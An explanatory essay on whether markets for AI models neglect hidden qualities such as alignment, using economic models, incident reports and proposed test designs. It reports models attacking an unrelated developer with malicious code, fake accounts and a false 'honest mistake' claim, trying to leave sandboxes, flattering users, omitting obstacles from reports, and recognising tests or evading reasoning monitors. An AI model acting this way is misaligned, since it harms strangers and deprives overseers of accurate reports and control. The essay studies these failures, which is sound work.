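Buyers sometimes pay for an AI product because of an accuracy figure that turns out to be wrong. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53 percent accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. According to the FTC, the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. Workado settled and agreed not to make accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

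A customer could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by running 20 texts through the detector, ten they had written themselves and ten written by a chatbot. A tool with 98 percent accuracy would get three or more wrong less than 1 percent of the time, while a tool with 53 percent accuracy would almost always do so.

The same customer would learn very little from ordinary use. People use a detector because they don't know who wrote a text, and they may never find out whether it was right. The tool is therefore close to a credence good in use, even though its quality is easy to test beforehand. Workado's sales suggest that many of its customers didn't run such a test, or ran it only on the kind of text the tool handled well.

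Enforcement like this is slow, so customers have already paid by the time a regulator acts. It also works best against precise claims, because a regulator can show that "98 percent accurate" is false but would struggle to disprove "highly accurate". A cautious seller may respond by publishing fewer numbers, which would leave buyers with even less information. A single case also can't show how common false claims are.

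### Which buyers can judge which qualities

How well buyers can judge a model from experience depends mostly on how many answers they can check. If one model gets 80 percent of a buyer's tasks right and another gets 70 percent, the buyer needs to check about 290 tasks from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

A company that runs 100 coding tasks a day on each model, with automatic tests, can do this in three days. Someone who checks five answers a week from each model would need more than a year. If that person can verify only one answer from each model every two weeks, it would take 11 years, and the developers would have replaced both models long before then.

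The evidence points to roughly the following division.

| Buyer | What the buyer can usually judge | What is likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A company using models every day on tasks with automatic checks | Success rate, speed and cost per finished task | Flaws that pass the checks, such as security holes |
| A professional working in his or her own field | Most errors, given time to look for them | Errors in parts that nobody reviews |
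| A regular chatbot subscriber | Style, speed and obvious mistakes | Confident guesses about unfamiliar facts |
| Someone seeking legal or medical advice once | Whether the answer is clear and reassuring | Whether the advice was right |

Hidden quality is therefore least likely to harm the market for coding tools, where buyers can check results and return every day. It is most dangerous in consumer advice, though that market is not necessarily unraveling already. AI developers often sell the same models to programmers and consumers, so consumers may benefit from the standards that programmers demand. This protection is weaker for qualities that programmers don't need, such as sound medical judgment, and for products that run on a different model.

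Experts can also check models for people who can't. Artificial Analysis and Harvey, a company that sells AI tools for lawyers, test models on 120 private legal tasks from 24 areas of law. Work that contains a serious invented claim gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Such a test could expose a weakness that a client wouldn't find by reading a contract summary. The client can use the result only if the legal service discloses which model it uses.

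## Checking whether goals and safety are where quality slips

A law firm can test whether a model invents court cases, but it can't easily test what the model would do if it worked alone for a week with access to the firm's email. Alignment is how far a model's goals and conduct match what its developer and users intend, and customers mostly learn about it when something goes wrong. That makes alignment a likely place for quality to slip, if it is slipping anywhere at the leading developers.

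The prices and test scores are consistent with a narrower version of the lemons claim, that markets improve the qualities buyers can see and neglect the rest. Evidence for or against this version has to come from problems that someone eventually observed.

### Why effort follows measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores drills them for the test and spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

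Suppose an hour of drilling for tests tires a teacher as much as an hour of encouraging curiosity. A bonus for test scores makes drilling pay more, so a teacher who cares only about pay will spend every hour on it. An equal bonus for curiosity would restore the balance, but the school can't measure curiosity. It can, however, drop the test bonus. A teacher on a fixed salary gains nothing by favoring either duty, and most people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this argument to explain why employers may pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their employees respond strongly to incentives.

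Customers can't put an AI developer on a fixed salary. Suppose a developer divides a budget of 100 between visible and hidden quality, and each quality score is ten times the square root of the amount spent on it. If a point of hidden quality brought in as much revenue as a point of visible quality, the developer would spend 50 on each, and both would score 71. If it brought in half as much, the developer would spend 80 on visible quality and 20 on hidden quality, for scores of 89 and 45. If it brought in a tenth as much, the developer would spend 99 and 1, for scores of nearly 100 and 10.

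Visible quality rises in this example because hidden quality falls, so better benchmark scores can't rule out neglect. Hidden quality can also improve while being neglected. If the budget grew a hundredfold and hidden quality still brought in a tenth as much per point as visible quality, the developer would spend 99 on hidden quality, raising its score from 10 to nearly 100. A fast-growing company could therefore be improving safety while giving it much too small a share of the budget. A more capable model may also need more safety work than its predecessor, so even a rising score might not be enough.

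The example assumes that the two kinds of work compete, but some work serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions precisely makes it more useful to a programmer and less likely to take unauthorized actions. Rewarding the visible benefit of such work also promotes the hidden one.

Companies usually make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, victims can sue and regulators set rules. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that these incentives appear weaker for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model any better than they can judge aviation software, so they can't offer less for a riskier one. They could wait to see which products fail, but that is a bad strategy if a failure might be irreversible. Askell and colleagues assumed as a worst case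 that companies care only about profit, though they didn't believe this of real companies.

### A cost that developers pay once per model

In the earlier example of two AI services, sellers of the good one paid 60 to supply each sale and left the market when the price fell below that. By contrast, a developer pays for most safety research once per model, whether the model generates a billion tokens or a trillion.

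Suppose alignment work on a new model costs $200 million (an invented figure). That is $2 per million tokens if the developer sells 100 trillion tokens, and 20 cents if it sells 1,000 trillion. But once the developer has spent the money, it will keep selling the model as long as the price covers the cost of running it, whichever figure applies. A careful developer that can't charge extra for its care therefore has little reason to leave the market, but it has a reason to spend less on aligning the next model.

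The likely failure is that companies stay in the market but under-invest, which an investigator who only counts departures will miss. A developer that makes $10 billion a year above its running costs would need only 2 percent more business for a year to earn back the $200 million. But it may not gain even that much business if customers can't tell that it did the work.

Some safety costs do recur. Software that monitors a model's answers uses computing power on every request, and a developer whose model refuses doubtful requests loses some sales. Delaying a release may cost more than either. Askell and colleagues point out that the first company to market can win customers who find it hard to switch and hire researchers before they become scarce. They add that in other industries latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader, so the cost of delay is uncertain.

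### Three other reasons for neglecting safety

Even if developers do neglect safety, buyers' ignorance may not be the reason. Three other explanations would produce much of the same evidence.

**Developers may not know their models' goals either.** Akerlof's argument assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Askell and colleagues warned that companies may struggle to measure the safety of their own systems, because neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, are hard to interpret. An overconfident company would then spend too little on safety without deceiving anyone.

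**The harm may fall on third parties.** Suppose a careful AI agent costs $20 more per job than a reckless one, and both finish the job. The reckless agent has a 1 percent chance of doing $10,000 of damage to a stranger's computers, an expected loss of $100. The careful agent avoids that loss, so it is better overall by $80. But a buyer who knows all this and pays for none of the damage still saves $20 by choosing the reckless agent. The buyer would choose the careful one only if made to pay for more than a fifth of the damage.

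**Companies may be racing.** If one company tests less in order to launch sooner, its rivals fall behind unless they test less too. Askell and colleagues argue that this can continue until even the winner gains very little, although every company would have preferred that they all keep up their safety work. Drug companies also want to launch quickly but don't race to the bottom in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

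The explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if buyers were better informed. Buyers could become better informed by learning everything the developer knows, or through a new test that reveals a model's goals to everyone, including the developer.

| Explanation for neglect | Buyers learn everything the developer knows | A new test reveals each model's goals to everyone |
|---|---|---|
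| Buyers can't see quality (lemons) | Buyers pay more for safer models, and developers spend more on safety | The same |
| Developers don't know either | Little changes | Developers fix faults they had missed, and buyers avoid models that still have them |
| Harm falls on third parties | Buyers keep choosing whichever model serves them best | The same, unless the law makes somebody pay for the damage |
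| Companies race | Companies keep cutting corners while being first is worth more than the sales they lose | The same, but companies can check whether rivals are keeping an agreement to slow down |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A company might race its competitors, misjudge its own model, and sell it to customers who wouldn't have paid for the missing safety work anyway.

### An update that users liked

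In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One of the new signals came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the teacher, except that the new measure affected the model's training rather than anyone's pay.

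Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, so the company had to weigh the testers' vague impression against the good results, and it decided to launch. It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

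Users and outside critics probably drove the withdrawal. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. OpenAI was also monitoring its own data that weekend. It then promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good.

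The lemons account explains this case badly. Users tried the product before most customers got it, and they approved. A few testers had warned OpenAI, but the company had not measured flattery, so it had no result to hide. The multitask argument and the developer's own ignorance explain the case much better.

It also suggests that a market will correct faults that annoy users. When Claude Code lost track of why it had changed a file, users complained or canceled. But flattery pleases users, so the feedback that would normally expose the fault rewards it instead.

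Suppose users compare an honest model with a slightly flattering one 100 times. In 80 comparisons they notice no difference and split their votes evenly. In 12 they prefer the flattery, and in 8 they catch the flattering model agreeing with a mistake and vote for the honest one. The flattering model wins by 52 votes to 48, and a developer that relies on these votes will release it. The April update was probably extreme enough that people who read other users' conversations could see the problem, and a milder version might have stayed on sale.

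Dormant faults produce no feedback until something triggers them. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 long tasks, a developer that tests it on 1,000 tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the fault. Customers who give the model a million such tasks a day would trigger it about 100 times a day, spread over so many people that each incident could look like bad luck. A fault that appears only when a model has unusual access, or when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, could stay dormant for much longer.

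### An attack on a stranger's software

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed a fault of this kind during hacking challenges. Models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious case. After failing to solve a challenge by permitted means, Claude Mythos 5 decided that the target used software from a public code-sharing site. It picked a project there belonging to a developer who had no connection to the test.

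Mythos 5 evaded the site's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code and emailed the developer urging them to approve it. Another developer warned that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 then used a fake account to defend the code, told a reviewer that the problem was an "honest mistake" and tried to put the malicious part back. The developer never accepted the code. Mythos 5 stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

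Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so customers would not have had exactly this product. Some of the challenges were also faulty because their instructions prohibited the route to the solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack along the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs.

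Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test whether it had misunderstood, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the worst case from just before the attack, with software simulating the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding evidence that the developer was a real and unrelated person.

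After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was outside its task. But when it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when a section telling it not to was also added.

Its reasons were often poor. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the developer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favored the conclusion that would let Mythos 5 carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training favored finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about that training to confirm it. If they are right, the multitask problem arose inside the training process, because it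 is easier to score whether a model solved a challenge than how it did so.

Better-informed buyers might not have prevented this. The developer whose project Mythos 5 attacked was not the customer, and a customer who cared only about solving the challenge would have preferred an attack that worked. Anthropic may not have known about the fault either. It had a similar incident of its own, in which its monitoring software would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

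Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
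| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

OpenAI's rate rose from 0 to 7 to 32 percent over successive models, but this is weak evidence that effort on safety is shrinking. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack seemed impractical. A more skilled later model with the same goals would find fewer attacks impractical, so the rate could rise without the goals getting worse. This explanation doesn't make the later model safer to use.

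Investigators don't always find problems. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants and found no confirmed case.

### A model that OpenAI didn't sell

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex the next month. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's safety standard. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, as saying that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and reporting what it had done.

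This is strong evidence against a simple lemons account. OpenAI knew something about its product that customers didn't. A seller in Akerlof's market would have sold the model at the usual price, but OpenAI withheld it.

OpenAI may have lost fairly little by this decision, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned launch of GPT-6.1. It also had reason to expect that customers would notice these faults, because an agent that changes files without permission, or reports work it hasn't done, annoys its user sooner or later. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a fault that customers might never discover.

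Fear of its own models probably influenced OpenAI more than buyers did. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments that had underscored the growing risks. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents acted against another company's systems. The other was early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Employees also resigned and former researchers issued public warnings, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

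The used-car comparison leaves out this motive. A car's seller is rid of the lemon after the sale, but an AI developer runs its models on its own computers, often before anyone else does. If a model ignores limits, the developer may be the first to be harmed, so it has a reason to care about some kinds of hidden quality even if no customer pays for them. This motive gives much less protection against faults that hurt only customers or strangers.

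Regulators may have contributed. OpenAI has published a governance framework that ties its safety practices to California's frontier AI law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. But OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, and it publicly cited its own safety standard as the reason for shelving GPT-6.1.

OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, includes requirements to contain models during research and to test their alignment before staff use them. A shortage of computing power could also slow releases. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because of heavy use of Astra. But a shortage wouldn't explain why the company named two failed safety evaluations when it shelved GPT-6.1, so safety was probably at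 least part of the reason for the delays.

Some of OpenAI's conduct looks like that of a company in a race. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment. Siddiqui writes that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. If buyers' ignorance were the main problem, a careful company would want to prove its model's safety and charge more for it. Asking competitors to slow down makes more sense if the company fears falling behind. A joint pause could also reduce competition for the leading companies, so the proposal doesn't prove that OpenAI was worried about safety.

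Outsiders can't easily check the standard that GPT-6.1 missed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but said such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Reporting was also one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. The new fault may have been milder, and OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex greatly reduce it. Customers have to trust OpenAI's judgment that GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard for sale and GPT-6.1 didn't.

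An agent that doesn't mention an obstacle can please a customer, at least at first. Someone who asks it to combine ten sales files and gets a neat total has no reason to suspect that it found only nine. In this case OpenAI disclosed the fault itself, but a customer who hasn't read the announcement still might not notice it.

Two public indices grade companies on this kind of openness, with poor results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 for what they disclose, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. The 2025 edition used new questions and covered new companies, which probably explains part of the fall. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave no company more than a C+ overall in the winter 2025 edition of its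 *AI Safety Index*, and none more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

Both indices rely heavily on published information, so a company that does careful work in private can score badly. Low scores are therefore better evidence that safety is hidden from buyers than that it is getting worse.

### Better scores from models that recognize tests

The best evidence that safety is improving is the fall from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Buyers probably didn't drive it, since they had little way of knowing how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers. Public embarrassment may have helped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, responds to AISI's incident and three others involving Claude models. But Mythos 5.1 was on the market by September 9, so Anthropic had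 probably done most of the training before AISI published its incident report on August 4.

AISI took no part in the safety checks before Mythos 5.1 launched. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never before released a model of this kind without submitting it to AISI. AISI's later tests were useful, but they came too late to influence the decision to release the model.

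Something other than better goals may also explain the lower rates. The newer Claude models much more often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the test.

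Suppose one model attacks in 60 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 199 of every 200 test runs, it will attack in 0.3 percent of them. A second model attacks in 0.3 percent of runs whether or not it suspects a test, so the two models get the same test score. But if the first model suspects a test in only half of its ordinary work, it will attack in 30 percent of comparable situations, a hundred times as often as the second.

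Recognizing a test doesn't always prevent an attack. Mythos 5 attacked in 60 percent of runs, and when the researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the task, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers. If both figures cover the same runs, then in at least 5 percent of them it attacked and also identified the test when asked. It may have thought about the purpose only because it was asked.

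A second kind of suspicion could instead make the test overstate the danger. A model may attack because it believes the people and computers around it are simulated and nobody will get hurt. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results. It was right, which makes its 32 percent attack rate hard to interpret. The attacks were still outside its assigned task, and a model could mistake real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did in July.

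The results also depended on when the test began. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attacked in the 100 new scenarios. But when Järviniemi and colleagues placed them in the original incident, with the malicious code nearly ready to submit, both often went ahead with the attack, even though they said when asked that it would harm a real person. Of the seven models in that experiment, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. A customer who saw only the 0.3 percent result would have a much better opinion of Mythos 5.1 than one who saw both results.

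Even a score of zero leaves some uncertainty. A rate of 0.3 percent implies roughly 300 runs or more. If Opus 5.5 also had 300 runs, zero attacks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 percent, and the true rate could be higher if the model recognized the test.

The problem is growing at OpenAI too. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes more signs that the model knew it was being tested. In some tests, it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Those monitors are one of the main ways to tell whether a model has recognized a test, so the two changes together make its good scores harder to trust.

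Training can make this worse. As Barez pointed out after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the cause. The model might learn to respect limits in general, or only in situations that resemble the tests. Either would raise its score, and a developer under pressure to launch would have little reason to check which it had learned.

Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning but still couldn't tell how much of the improvement in newer Claude models came from better alignment. Anthropic knows more about how it trained the models but hasn't settled the question either, so buyers may lack information that no seller has.

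## Designing data that could show a hidden decline

We can't tell from the evidence so far whether alignment is slipping. To find out, an investigator would need to measure how often models fail in ways customers don't notice, whether buyers would pay to avoid those failures, and how developers respond. No single study can measure all of this, but a sealed test, a comparison of matched models, an event study and a purchasing experiment could together measure most of it.

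### How many trials a test needs

Suppose an AI agent claims to have finished work it skipped in 2 percent of trials, and its successor does so in 3 percent. To detect the difference, an investigator needs this many trials for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For failure rates of 2 and 3 percent, the formula gives about 3,800 trials per model. If a trial costs $1 (an invented figure), comparing the two models costs about $7,600.

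These should be 3,800 different tasks. Running 760 tasks five times each would provide less information, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. If results from the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the repeated design needs three times as many trials.

Rare failures are far harder to track. If the rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 100,000, the formula gives 7.8 million trials per model, and the comparison costs nearly $16 million. A test with 3,800 trials would have less than a 4 percent chance of producing even one such failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a test that is much too small almost always shows zero failures, so it can't distinguish a rate of one in ten billion from a far lower one.

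Some methods reduce the testing needed to estimate rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a failure, then used the highest-risk questions to predict failures in larger sets of questions. Its forecasts worked for sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the one tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model toward harmful answers and uses the results to estimate how often they would occur without steering. Steering usually requires access to a model's internals, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers a method that doesn't and tests it on 12 models. None of these methods can account for a trigger unlike anything in the test questions.

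### A sealed test rerun on old models

The most direct way to look for a decline is to give old and new models the same test, without letting developers see it first.

1. Choose one trait and define a failure precisely before testing any model.
2. Write several batches of tasks that resemble real work. Assign tasks to batches at random so that the batches are about equally hard.
3. Run one batch on every available model, old and new, in the same week and with the same settings.
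4. Mix the answers together and have the same people grade them without knowing which model wrote which.
5. Publish that batch with the results, and use a new batch for the next round. Run the old models again too, because a change in their scores would show that the new batch is harder or easier.

Publishing each used batch lets outsiders check the work. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) warns that closed tests lose this scrutiny and make it harder to tell why a score changed. For private tests, *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) recommends recording the exact version of the tasks, the code and any model used as a judge, and advises against using a service that won't promise to limit the data it keeps.

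Keeping the test secret is difficult because a closed model normally runs on the developer's servers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that even private tests of such models send their questions there. The investigator has to trust everyone at the developer not to use the questions in training, even by accident.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a possible solution in November, using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The developer and the evaluator each check a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave and approve the code. The developer then uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the questions, and only the agreed results come out. The encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing cost. Legal agreements and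 code review take much more effort.

The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that no model had processed before. That model is small, and a frontier model would need many linked machines. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and they relied on a Google service to verify the enclave's fingerprint. Half of the 30 authors work at Google. The system protects against accidental leaks, but an evaluator who distrusts Google would still have reason to worry.

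Withdrawn models are a more urgent problem. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that used 15 models in May and June 2026. By August 17, ten were no longer available, so nobody could repeat the study. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports a median of 538 days between a biomedical paper's publication and the retirement of a model it used.

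Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but only the developer can keep a closed one. An enclave could help here too, since a developer could load an old model into one for a day without putting it back on sale. Until developers agree to do that, an investigator should run the first batch now and save every answer, so that later graders can compare old answers with new ones even if the old models are gone.

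### What repeated tests have found so far

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) is the closest thing to such a panel. They gave the same 726 harmful requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba, and later to a successor of each. People rated the answers 82,256 times. At a minute per rating, that is nearly 1,400 hours, so grading can easily cost more than running the models.

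Harmful requests succeeded more often against the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, and less often against the newer Mistral model. The size of the increase is unclear. Ford and colleagues report an overall rise of 8 points for OpenAI, but the rates they list for GPT-4o and GPT-5 imply about 21. For Anthropic, they report 10 points, but the listed rates imply at least 16. Different people rated the old and new answers, so part of the rise could also come from stricter rating of the new ones.

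The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also refused fewer requests outright. Needless refusals annoy customers, so these developers may have improved something customers notice at the expense of something they don't. The multitask argument predicts this trade-off, but two generations of models are too few to show whether the change will continue.

Suicide prevention may be another example of a hidden decline. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies. All of them recommended outside help to users who mentioned suicide, but they differed greatly in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. The study tested two versions each of five chatbots, and the newer version stopped sooner in every case. Whether this is worse for users depends on what the chatbot does instead, since repeating the same advice might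 drive someone away.

Other results don't show a steady decline. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time against the second generation of Google's open-weight Gemma models, 34 percent against the third and 12 percent against the fourth. Each figure comes from only three runs of an automated attack program, so the differences may partly reflect chance.

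Anthropic ran something close to the sealed test on its own models while investigating four incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. In one scenario, the model could complete a hacking challenge only by going outside the permitted targets. In another, it could finish a task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, its closed working environment. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

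| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox test shows a large improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, but the hacking challenge shows a rise in harmful actions from 21 to 31 percent, about the smallest difference that 150 runs per model can distinguish from chance. Investigators therefore have to choose which trait to measure before they see the results. The harmful actions also occurred only in runs where the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake, so the rates in real work could be very different.

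Anthropic also measured biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, most older models averaged between 4.5 and 6, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. This is evidence against a decline, but it comes from 12 scenarios run five times each. Anthropic picked scenarios that had already brought out the fault in Mythos 5 and other models. Models that weren't used to pick the scenarios would tend to score lower, even with no real improvement.

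As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published results from a sealed test of one alignment trait rerun on several generations of competing frontier models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which scores models on 37 behaviors, lists tracking successive releases as future work. In August, *Long-term Measurements* (2026) said alignment research still focused on risks visible at a single point in time.

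### When models recognize the test

Sealing a test keeps developers from training on it, but a model can still recognize it as a test. In a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly because it thought such recognition might have weakened the alignment results. METR knew of minor misconduct that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

Suppose an old model fails in 3 percent of trials and mentions that it may be in a test in 10 percent. Its successor fails in 2 percent and mentions a test in 60 percent. The successor looks safer overall, but if both models fail only when they don't mention a test, it fails in 5 percent of those trials (2 out of 40), compared with 3.3 percent for the old model (3 out of 90).

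An investigator should therefore publish both rates, although a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Records of ordinary work would be better evidence. A developer whose model handles a million tasks a day collects 7.8 million trials within eight days, enough to track the one-in-100,000 failure. While looking for incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own research, testing and training, and no outsider could collect anything similar.

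Outside investigators sometimes get access to such records. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and employees. Under a similar agreement, an investigator could choose a type of failure, have the developer search its customer records for it, check a random sample of the results and publish the failure rate. Privacy rules would complicate this, and the developer could refuse whenever it expected bad results.

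### Comparing models that cost the same

To test whether hidden quality affects sales, an investigator can match models on price and capability, measure their hidden faults independently, and check whether the safer ones sell better. A trend in hidden quality alone wouldn't show this. The sales data could come from OpenRouter or Vercel, and the fault data from the sealed test or an existing ranking such as *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which compares 18 models. If the faults have already been measured, the study would mainly require a few months of an analyst's time.

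GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 would have made a good pair to compare because in September they had the same token prices and nearly equal scores on Epoch's overall index. AISI's published results cover Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 but not Fable 5.1, so somebody would have to test Fable 5.1 first.

A pair like this is most informative if the fault becomes public partway through, because sales before publication show whether customers had noticed the fault in use, and sales afterwards show whether they care about it once they know.

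This design wouldn't work well alone because there are too few frontier developers. With only five pairs, the result wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the safer model outsold the other in every pair, because chance alone would produce five wins for the safer models or five for the less safe ones about 6 percent of the time. The same developers would also appear in several pairs, so a preference for one brand could look like a preference for safety.

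The pairs also need similar refusal rates. Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low harm rates partly to frequent refusals, and customers who avoid such a model may be avoiding the refusals rather than undervaluing safety.

### Tracking customers after a failure becomes public

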